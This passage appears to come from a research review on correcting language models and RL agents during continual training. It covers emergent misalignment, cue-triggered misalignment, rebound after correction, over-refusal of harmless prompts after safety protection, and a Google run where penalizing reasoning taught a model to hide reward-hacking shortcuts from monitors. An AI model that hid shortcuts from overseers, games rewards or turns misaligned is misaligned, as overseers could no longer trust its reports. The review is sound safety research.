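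where λ sets the strength of the protection. The store held only 250 prompts for the math task. The cost was a fall in math accuracy from 24.8 to 22.0 percent. EWC, which protects individual weights, did much worse. The model still complied with 44.8 percent of harmful requests after math training, and after programming training its score on coding problems was 8.5 percent, compared with 20.7 percent after plain fine-tuning.

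The math result seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that training on math problems rarely weakened refusals. The results probably differ because Cao's group started from finished chat models and trained for only 200 updates, whereas Alssum and colleagues added a small amount of safety training to a base model and then fine-tuned it for much longer. How easily a model loses a skill seems to depend on how firmly it learned that skill, as well as on the new data.

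DER also made models refuse too many harmless prompts. In a version of the experiment where a tenth of the math data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 percent after plain fine-tuning and 3.0 percent with LwF. Designers who measured only harmful compliance would miss these refusals.

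Alssum and colleagues report results only for finished models, so a temporary loss of refusals could have gone unnoticed. There is reason to expect such a loss, because DER's penalty is zero until the model's scores move away from the stored ones, and the same condition produces a stability gap in image classifiers. Users won't encounter the drop if developers release only the finished model, but they might if the system keeps learning while in service.

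### Stopping before the side effects

Developers can also limit damage by stopping training early, if the model learns the intended change before the side effects appear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured this timing for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They trained 12 open models to write insecure code and tested versions saved every few updates. They also trained the same models on secure code for comparison.

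Only two of the 12 models became broadly misaligned in both of their runs, but broad misalignment appeared in seven runs overall. In those seven, the last saved version without detectable misalignment had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task. Stopping there would have kept at least 90 percent of the task in five runs, and 87 and 75 percent in the other two.

Early stopping worked less well when the task was closer to the side effect. When models learned to give reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after an average of 39 percent of the training progress, and early stopping could not prevent it in any run while keeping 90 percent of the task. Truthfulness also declined in 13 of the insecure-code runs. Early stopping prevented this in 11 of them, but in the other two the decline began when the model had learned 6 percent of the task or less.

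"Without detectable misalignment" means the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so some damage may already have been present. Developers also have to know which side effects to test for. The models in this study were learning something bad, whereas a correction normally teaches something good. The results show that a task and its side effects can develop at different speeds, but they don't establish when it is safe to stop a correction.

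The refusal experiments suggest that some side effects appear too early for this approach. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, a median of 9 of the final 22 points of extra compliance had appeared by update 25 of 200. If there is a stability gap, stopping early could make matters worse, because a model saved ten updates after a switch might be at its lowest performance.

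Stopping early also leaves part of the correction unlearned. If the task is to remove a bad habit, a model that has learned 93 percent of the task may still show some of the habit. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't have access to saved versions of GPT-4o, so they tested a smaller learning rate instead. At 3 percent of the normal rate, the model kept 97.7 percent of the task and lost 76.5 percent of the misalignment. For a deployed learner, slower updates would also make the old behavior last longer.

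### Blending the old objective into the new

A different approach is to make the switch itself gradual. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, train for a while on a mixture of the two objectives:

mixed objective = (1 − α) × old objective + α × new objective

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of updates, after which only the new objective remains. This strongly protects the old skills at the start, when the other methods provide almost no protection.

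When Patil and colleagues trained a model on small photographs in five tasks, a gradual version of experience replay caused a much smaller temporary drop than an abrupt switch. The old examples kept some weight permanently in this test. The researchers also adapted a large image model to new styles of picture. Keeping the old objective for only 5 to 25 percent of the training preserved much of the ability that an abrupt switch destroyed, and the model also learned the new pictures slightly better. In language models, mixing pretraining data into the start of instruction training reduced the loss of general abilities.

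The method needs the old objective, or stored data that represent it, but the designers have just found that objective to be wrong. In the earlier example, the trick is worth 10 to the learner and honest work is worth 5. If the designers cut the trick's reward to 0 but blend the change in linearly over 1,000 updates, the trick's mixed reward is 10 × (1 − α), which stays above 5 until update 500. Until then, training would continue to teach the learner that the trick is the better choice.

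Patil and colleagues came close to testing this conflict when they repeatedly shuffled the labels of a set of photographs, making most of the old answers wrong. A short period of blending still improved accuracy on the new labels, apparently because the model kept its way of analyzing pictures and changed mainly its final layer. Blending throughout training made accuracy significantly worse. The experiment measured how well the model learned the new answers but doesn't show how long it kept giving the old ones, which would matter more to users if those answers were harmful.

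Stored examples create the same difficulty. When Alssum and colleagues filled 30 percent of the math data with compliant answers to harmful requests, a model protected by DER complied with only 4.8 percent of them, compared with 84.8 percent after plain fine-tuning. This resistance was useful because the stored behavior was good, but DER's penalty would have worked against the correction if the store had contained the behavior that designers wanted to remove.

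Designers could try to protect only the parts of the old objective that were right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' correction term might help identify these parts, since it stays near zero where the original reward was right. If a coding assistant issues broken tool calls, designers could rehearse old examples of good code and leave out every example with a broken call. This works only if they can recognize the fault in the stored data. A habit such as flattery may appear in thousands of otherwise useful answers, and rehearsing those answers would preserve the flattery too.

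## Fine-tuning experiments: how much of the old behavior survives or returns

Some faults almost disappear after very little training on good answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the misaligned model on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers to 44 test prompts were still misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well and left 0.5 percent misaligned. Wang and colleagues give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, and 35 updates of four make 140, but all three figures are far below the 6,000 examples that caused the problem.

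How the misalignment arose may explain the speed. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it improved the misaligned models. They suggest that the model had already learned such characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples made one of them more active. If so, a correction only has to make that character less active again, and the model has little new to learn.

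Wang and colleagues say their results don't imply that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment. On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviors became less frequent, but some hadn't returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data therefore suppressed the broader misalignment but left more of the habit that had caused it, and designers of a deployed system usually want to remove the habit.

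### How answer length can make a repair look faster

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They tested versions saved during training by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed, so the short correction appeared to have made it immune to relapse.

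However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets similar in length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore have come from a change in the answers' form. Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but not that it is an illusion.

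This is a problem when measuring a correction, because corrected answers often differ from the old ones in style as well as content. Careful replies, for example, are usually longer than careless ones. Rao and colleagues used one base model and mostly one dataset, so their result doesn't show how much of the recovery in GPT-4o had the same cause. But it is a reason to distrust very small numbers like 40 unless the experimenters matched the answers for length.

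### Faults that remain in familiar contexts

A repaired model may also behave well in general but badly in situations that resemble its old training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked the repaired model eight questions that tend to reveal misalignment, such as how to make money quickly. They asked these questions both alone and with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the old coding examples.

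After training on 10,000 good examples, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, did not drop meaningfully. With the coding instruction, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times its rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

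The 0.41 percent rate is small, amounting to about ten bad answers out of 2,400, compared with about one in the standard test. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from each of three training runs. They chose questions likely to bring out misalignment, so neither rate predicts how often ordinary users would see a bad answer.

The difference still matters for testing. If a developer sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer would be about 28 percent without the coding instruction and about 96 percent with it. The developer would also need to ask the right questions, because the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight. An average over all cases could hide the behavior, as with Composer's broken tool calls.

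Dubiński and colleagues found much larger differences when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training:

| GPT-4o training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | close to zero | 0.41% |

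Training on good data afterwards seems to have removed far more of the fault than mixing good data with bad did. The mixed models seem to have learned two sets of behavior and to switch between them according to the prompt. The prompts that trigger the bad behavior can be only loosely related to the original fault. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were poisonous, all of them for fish dishes, and the rest were ordinary. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

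Developers sometimes keep the bad examples but add an explanation that makes the behavior acceptable, hoping the model won't generalize it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but its misaligned answers averaged 7.1 percent when a similar note about teaching accompanied the questions.

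To find such faults, testers have to guess which cues matter, but work by Wang and colleagues suggests a way to reduce the guessing. When they trained models on mixed data, the feature linked to dubious characters became more active with only 5 percent bad examples, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. Developers could check whether this activity returns to its original level after a correction. But they would need to know which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues found theirs by studying models whose fault was already obvious.

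### Deleting bad examples or replacing them

Developers who retrain in cycles can also revise the training data. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) asked whether it is better to remove the bad examples or replace them with good ones. In one experiment, Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. A grader then scored the model's answers to 150 new tasks that could be gamed, on a scale from 0 (no hacking) to 100. The model scored 63.5, up from 20.9 before this training.

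Epifano then trained new copies after changing 151 of the hacking examples, a quarter of the total. Deleting these examples lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it by 21.0 points. This was just short of the 21.3-point threshold Epifano had set before the experiment, which was half the increase caused by the bad training. The 21.0-point estimate comes from three runs and is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.9 to 34.0 points.

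Deletion probably failed because it left 454 other examples that all taught the same lesson. It also added no evidence that the lesson was wrong, and Composer's original training had included none either.

A larger set of experiments used bad medical advice; training on it makes the same model broadly misaligned. Epifano mixed 6,849 bad answers with an equal number of ordinary conversations and changed different shares of the bad answers before training.

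| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Replacing bad answers dilutes the bad data more than deleting the same number, but dilution can't be the whole reason replacement works. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers also shrinks the training set, so bad answers still make up 43 percent of it, whereas replacing a quarter lowers their share to 37.5 percent. Deleting half of them lowered their share further, to 33 percent, yet that model gave misaligned answers more often than the one with a quarter replaced.

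The content of the replacements seems to matter. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers reworded without changing the advice, the misalignment rate was 29.6 percent, no better than with the original data. Correct answers to different medical questions helped, but less than correct answers to the original ones. The rate was 23.1 percent when a quarter of the bad answers were deleted and the same number of new questions with good answers were added, compared with 19.5 percent when the original questions were given correct answers instead. This difference is uncertain because it was statistically clear in the first three runs but not in the next three.

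All these models learned from the edited data from the start. Epifano also tested whether good examples could repair a model that had already learned the bad advice, which is closer to a correction during deployment. Epifano trained the misaligned models for 107 more updates on one of three sets of 1,712 examples: corrected answers to some of the original medical questions, correct answers to other medical questions, or general conversation.

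The misalignment rate fell from 28.5 percent to 2.4 percent after training on the corrected answers, to 2.5 percent after training on the other medical answers, and to 14.9 percent after training on general conversation. General conversation helped, but medical answers helped much more, even when they didn't repeat the questions on which the model had learned to misbehave. This is useful for developers who no longer have the faulty data.

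The experiment also partly addresses the objection about answer length. Epifano told the program that wrote the corrections to stay within 25 percent of the original length, and chose general conversations with answers about as long as the corrections, so a sudden switch to much longer answers is unlikely to explain the repair. However, the repair used more than 1,600 examples, whereas 40 had at first seemed sufficient to Rao and colleagues.

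The repair was incomplete. The original model scored 85.5 out of 100 for the quality of its medical answers. The score ended 10.5 points lower after repair with the corrected answers and 12.8 points lower after repair with the other medical answers. Epifano didn't test for misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, or check whether the repair would survive further training.

### Elasticity: why later training might undo a correction

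Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned behavior is generally fragile because fine-tuning uses far less data than *pretraining*, the stage in which a model first learns language. They call this property *elasticity* and divide it into two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. *Rebound* is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly toward that behavior when later training works against the fine-tuning.

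They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text well is therefore the same as training it to store the text in fewer bits.

A model of limited size can't compress all its training data optimally, so it achieves the best overall compression by favoring the larger dataset. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a change that adds one bit per token of fine-tuning data still reduces the total number of bits if it saves more than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token of pretraining data.

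Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when a small third set of data is added. They derive that the model's fit to each of the first two sets changes in inverse proportion to its size, apart from constant factors:

size of pretraining data × change in fit = size of fine-tuning data × change in fit

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The larger data set acts as the stiffer spring, which stretches less when pulled. If the pretraining data set were 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data set, the fit to the fine-tuning data would change about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

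This result is hard to apply to actual fine-tuning because the derivation describes a model fitted to all three data sets together. In practice, developers train on one set after another, so the pretraining text is absent during later rounds and can influence the result only through the weights it has already shaped. The compression argument makes rebound plausible, but doesn't establish how strong it will be in ordinary sequential training. Ji and colleagues name a different main limitation of their theory, which is that they had to assume a particular distribution of frequencies in the data.

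One study tested resistance by fine-tuning three models on a data set in three parts and saving a version after each part. It then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Returning to earlier behavior was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the error during training. The difference was sometimes substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the cause may not be resistance, since returning may have been easier simply because the later versions had already behaved that way earlier in training.

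To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. The models with the most positive or safe training did best at first, but they deteriorated fastest when the opposite training began and ended up worse than the others. After the initial drop, further decline was slow. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that the models were by then close to their pretrained behavior and resisted moving further.

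The initial drop was faster in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). This fits the theory, but such models may also learn faster from any new data, including data that contradict their earlier training.

Training on harmless examples can also move a model back toward its earlier behavior. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026) found that ordinary examples that called for the largest weight changes moved models closer to their pretrained outputs than examples that called for moderate changes.

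Whether elasticity helps or hinders a correction depends on where the fault came from. If pretraining text contained the unwanted behavior, rebound works against the correction, and later fine-tuning on other data may bring the behavior back. If the fault came from a later stage, such as training on a badly designed reward, a return toward pretrained behavior would help remove it. Emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning also comes from a later stage, so elasticity might help explain why it is so easy to repair.

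### Driving forces, rebound forces and traces of old training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also predict rebound, but derive it from the updates themselves instead of the size of past data sets. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and work out how one small update changes it. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token and changing one token's score doesn't affect the others directly, the result is

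change in S = η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ p(i) × [a(i) − b(i)]

rebound force = −S × Σ a(i)² + (1 − S) × Σ b(i)²

Here η is the learning rate and p(i) is how often answer i appears in the new training data. When the model gives an acceptable answer, a(i) is the probability that it chooses answer i, and b(i) is the corresponding probability when it gives an unacceptable one. The driving force is positive if the new data resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones.

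The sums of squares measure how narrowly the model's responses are concentrated on a few wordings. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and both its refusals and its harmful answers are spread evenly over ten wordings. The rebound force is then −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If the model always refuses in the same words, the sum of squares for refusals rises from 0.1 to 1 and the rebound force becomes −0.89, about 11 times as strong. If the next round of training contains neither refusals nor harmful answers, the driving force is zero, and the model with one fixed refusal loses its good behavior much faster than the model with ten.

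Under the formula, the model's behavior changes only when the new data no longer support it. If the new data match what the model already does, the driving force in the first example is exactly +0.08, which cancels the rebound force. The rebound force therefore doesn't make the model drift back on its own.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction that safety learned from narrow examples is easier to undo. They trained models on four sets of safety examples, ranging from refusals that all used one template to refusals in many styles, and then trained them further on either harmful answers or ordinary instructions. In both cases, models that had learned from the narrower sets lost safety faster, even though all the models started equally safe. Designers who want a correction to last should therefore prefer varied examples of the right behavior to many copies of one approved reply.

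Models that had first learned unsafe or misaligned behavior also rebounded, returning quickly to their starting level when they trained on good data, just as safe models did when they trained on bad data. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' quick repair of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues found a rapid return regardless of how long the first stage of training lasted, but in Ji and colleagues' experiments, more training in the first stage made the later drop faster.

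The more important problem for a simple elasticity account is that earlier training can still affect a model after its measured behavior has returned to about its original level. Huang and colleagues trained models in three stages. In the misalignment version, the models first trained on misaligned answers for varying lengths of time, then on good answers until their measured misalignment was back to about its original level, and then on the misaligned answers again. Models with more misaligned training in the first stage became misaligned faster in the third, even though all the models had looked similar just before it. The same happened with safety training and with positive or negative film reviews.

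A pull toward pretraining alone would not predict this effect of history. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a trace of the first stage that the alignment score can't detect. The score measures only how often the model gives acceptable answers, so the correction can restore it without restoring the original mix of unacceptable answers. If that mix still resembles the old training data, the driving force is stronger when such data return.

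There is some direct evidence of a trace in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. After long misaligned training and a correction that restored the original score, the model still gave the old misaligned text about 20 percent more probability per token than it had before any of this training, in each of three runs. When unsafe training reversed earlier safety training, the increase for the safety-training text was about 40 percent. Some of this may reflect familiarity with the style of the old examples rather than their harmful content. The faster relearning is better evidence that the trace affects behavior.

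Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces themselves in a large model, so their experiments show only that behavior changes in the way the formula predicts. Their theory also assumes that training on one example affects others in a fairly stable way throughout training. It covers fine-tuning on target answers with limited data, and they leave open how well it applies to the largest training runs or to reinforcement learning.

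For a deployed learner, the third stage can happen by accident. If developers keep training on records of real use, those records may include outputs from before the correction or users' requests for the same behavior. A model that once had the fault could then return to it after fewer such examples than a model that never had the fault would need to learn it.

### Relearning as a measurement

A clean test result is also hard to interpret in research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A model may stop giving certain information because the information is gone, or because training has made it less likely to appear in answers. Huang and colleagues discuss experiments by Hu and colleagues in which small amounts of loosely related, harmless text brought back behavior that unlearning had seemed to remove. The results suggest that current unlearning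 methods often suppress knowledge without removing it.

Evaluators can test for traces of the old behavior by comparing how quickly it is learned by two models, one that had the behavior and was then corrected and one that never had it. If the first reaches a given rate of the behavior after 20 updates and the second needs 200, some trace of the behavior survived the correction, even though ordinary questioning didn't reveal it. If both need about 200, there is less reason to think that a trace remains.

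The models being compared need to show the old behavior equally often at the start. If the corrected model shows it slightly more often, that difference explains part of its lead without any hidden trace. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues chose saved versions whose scores were closest to the original model's before the third stage. The choice of comparison model also matters, because a model that has learned a lot about a related subject may pick up the removed knowledge quickly without ever having had it.

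Huang and colleagues' explanation applies only to knowledge that the model gained through fine-tuning and to unlearning methods that lower the probability of unwanted text. They exclude knowledge from pretraining and methods that directly alter the model's internal representations. Researchers can still run a relearning test in those cases, but they would need a different explanation for its result.

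### Hidden shortcuts after a penalty

A correction can also change what a model reports about its behavior more than it changes the behavior. Google found such a case in a small training run, not part of any production model, where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

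Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

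If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the training by counting suspicious words would have seen the count fall by more than half and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

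Google also examined a comparable run in which the system that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because a model can also learn more shortcuts by training longer on tasks that reward them. To measure this kind of correction, developers have to examine the solutions themselves, for example by checking whether a program solves the task or only passes the tests.

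## Safety tests during adaptation: what faster relearning costs

Faster adaptation ends an old fault sooner, but the larger updates and extra exploration add risks, and designers have less time to check each version before it acts. How much risk is acceptable depends on how harmful the old fault is. If a coding assistant issues broken tool calls, a few more days of them are a nuisance, while a hurried fix that made it delete users' files would be far worse. A quick change is worth more risk when the assistant is already deleting files.

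### Limits on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward. Each action earns a reward and also incurs a cost, such as 1 for every step on which a robot exceeds a speed limit. The learner looks for the policy with

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designers set. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, call this a soft constraint, because it has to hold only on average.

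A limit on average harm, like a bound on total regret, allows harm to be concentrated in a short period. For example, a limit of 1 percent over 20,000 steps allows violations on 200 steps. A learner that normally uses half of that allowance could commit violations on another 100 steps in a row just after a correction and still comply.

A correction can cause such a burst even if it leaves the limit alone. Many methods enforce the limit by subtracting λ × cost from the reward, and they adjust the weight λ during training:

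new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

Suppose each speeding violation earns a robot 1 extra unit of reward, and the penalty λ has settled near 1, just high enough to deter speeding. The designers then raise the reward for speed so that each violation earns 5. With η = 0.01 and ten more violations than allowed in each training round, λ rises by 0.1 per round, so speeding still increases the robot's net reward for about 40 rounds. A larger η would shorten this period, but λ could then overshoot and make the robot too cautious to move.

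Designers can prevent bursts by turning the total allowance into a limit on each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, divides the remaining allowance by the number of remaining steps. An allowance of 10 over 100 steps gives 0.1 per step. If the first 20 steps use 6, the other 80 get 0.05 each. The method lowers the limit further when it forecasts dangerous conditions. It works only if some available action stays under the limit, and a car already too close to the one ahead may have none.

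### What control engineers learned about adapting too fast

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limits and is designed only to find the best final policy. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) compare reinforcement learning with control theory, the engineering of steering machines and other changing systems. They point out that following the gradient toward a better policy doesn't ensure good *transient* behavior, or behavior during the adjustment. The objective measures how good a policy is, but not how much harm the learner does while using earlier policies. Designers can add penalties for unsafe behavior, but the learner may still incur them while it learns.

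The two aims don't always conflict. As Vernade and colleagues note, a learner that nearly always takes the best-rated action also starts reducing its costs early. They attribute the two fields' different priorities to their origins. Reinforcement learning developed largely in simulators, often without safety limits, while control engineers worked with physical machines and put stability before optimal performance.

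Adaptive control emerged in the 1960s, partly from work on high-performance aircraft. An adaptive controller compares a machine's motion with the desired motion and changes its own settings to reduce the difference. The *adaptation gain* determines how large these changes are, much like a learning rate.

Engineers found that a high gain could make a machine unstable. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) examined controllers whose model of the machine left out its fastest movements, such as vibrations in a flexible part. The paper analyzed five kinds of instability, one of which was "fast adaptation."

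A simplified example shows how a detail missing from the model can make fast correction dangerous. Suppose a controller removes a share g of the error it measures at each step. With g = 1.2, an error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and soon disappears. Now suppose the measurement arrives one step late, and the designers didn't know this:

new error = current error − g × previous error

With the delay, the faster controller's error (g = 1.2) swings to −1.4, then to 1.9, then to −2.6, and keeps growing. The slower controller's error (g = 0.2) shrinks steadily and falls below 0.1 after eight steps.

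Adapting slowly also has drawbacks. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* (2006) explains that a high gain produces rapid oscillations in the control signal, while a low gain lets the machine stray far from its intended path during the transition. It proposes a filter that removes these oscillations, so that the controller can update its estimates quickly without jerking the machine. *Improving Transient Performance of Adaptive Control Architectures using Frequency-Limited System Error Dynamics* (2013) still describes a critical trade-off between stability and speed in most adaptive controllers. *Dynamic Adaptation Gains for Nonlinear Systems with Unmatched Uncertainties* (2023) proposes slowing adaptation only for the settings whose adjustment could cause instability.

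Vernade and colleagues showed the same caution in an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. When they halved the friction in its joints, its fixed policy performed much worse. An adaptive controller between the policy and the joints let the runner recover, but only with a step size of 10⁻⁷, because larger steps risked instability.

A period without large errors doesn't prove that adaptation has finished safely, either. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes "bursting", which can occur when a system's routine operation provides too little information to determine the controller's settings. Small disturbances can then make the settings drift unnoticed until large errors suddenly appear.

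### A filter that tightens before a change

A *shield* checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. Most shields apply a fixed risk limit. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a shield that tightens this limit when conditions are about to change faster than the learner can safely follow.

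The learner is a simulated car merging onto a highway where the traffic varies in density, speed and aggressiveness. One neural network condenses the car's recent experience into a list of numbers that describes the current traffic. Another predicts what that list will be ten updates later. The distance between the two lists, A, is the predicted size of the change in traffic.

The program compares A with C, which represents the largest changes the learner has handled safely. To find C, it collects past changes after which violations stayed below a tolerated rate for 1,000 steps, and takes a value near the top of their range. It then calculates

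ρ = A/C

and, if ρ is greater than 1, lowers the risk limit:

risk limit = normal limit − k × (ρ − 1)

For example, if C is 2 and the forecast change is 3, ρ is 1.5. With a normal limit of 0.5 and k = 0.4, the limit falls to 0.3. An action with a predicted risk of 0.4 would normally pass, but the shield now replaces it with the safest permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action passes. During training, the program can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions whenever ρ exceeds 1.

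A weakness of C is that it counts only successes. If the learner recovered from one change of size 3 but failed after nine others of that size, the one success could still help raise C.

Tomashevskiy trained DQN drivers for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. At every step, the traffic had a 50% chance of changing. The table shows the share of steps with a safety violation, such as a collision or too small a gap.

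| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

Just after a change, the full method had 36 percent fewer violations than the baseline. Its advantage over the shield alone was within the margin of error, and the shield alone did better on the other two measures.

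Some of these figures are inconsistent with their definitions. Each period just after a change is a stretch of 1,000 steps, so the average over such periods can't exceed the rate in the worst 1,000 steps. Yet with the shield alone, the average is 5.10 percent and the worst rate is 3.35 percent. The figures for the reward penalty have the same problem. Either some of the figures are wrong or they come from different data.

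The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery from a single change, because the traffic changed on about half of all steps and each 1,000-step period therefore contained about 500 more changes. Without a safety mechanism, the violation rate was almost the same just after a change as thousands of steps later, so there was no visible burst of violations to prevent. Tomashevskiy also tested changes as rare as one step in 100, and the full method still had fewer early violations, though the size of the difference varied.

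A shield could achieve low violation rates by making the car brake all the time. The program recorded every intervention, but Tomashevskiy reports neither how many there were nor how much reward the drivers earned. The earlier study of step-by-step limits, which used the same merging task, gives some idea of how much reward might be lost. Without constraints, Tomashevskiy counted 165 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed limits reduced violations by 97 percent, to 4.8, and reward by a third, to 119. Adaptive limits reduced violations further, to 1.6, and reward by another 8 percent, to 110. The program also read the type of traffic directly from the simulator, which a real car couldn't do.

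In a later version, Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety measures did not reduce reward. Traffic changed only between episodes, with a 30 percent chance of a change each time. The collision rate fell from 17.5 percent without safety measures to 6.7 percent with a fixed limit and 0.2 percent with the full method. Reward rose from 10.5 to 11.7, although the car kept smaller distances from others. These results come from only three seeds, and Tomashevskiy leaves the frequency of interventions to future work.

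### Staying within limits while keeping old skills

Without a shield, safe behavior is learned, and the learner can forget it like any other skill. Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods, including two of their own, in three simulations. HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot lost or regained legs every million steps while their speed limits stayed the same. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and then do all three tasks again.

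The arm experiment comes closest to a corrected objective, because each task has its own reward function while the rule about the mug stays the same. The objects on the table change too, so the reward isn't the only cause of what followed.

One of the methods, CPO, limits expected cost each time it updates the policy. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again at the second switch to the button, although the arm had already trained on that task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the limit when the reward changes. The learners were told when each task began, but this didn't prevent the rise in violations.

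The table compares four of the methods, with results averaged over five runs. PPO has no safety mechanism. CPPO-PID adjusts the penalty weight λ with a technique from control engineering. Safe EWC, one of the team's own methods, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and uses EWC to protect weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Cost is the number of speeding steps for the runner and the degrees of tilt for the mug.

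| Method | Runner: total cost | Runner: share of gains lost on return to a task | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 24% | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 496 | 59% | 85% | 68,818 |
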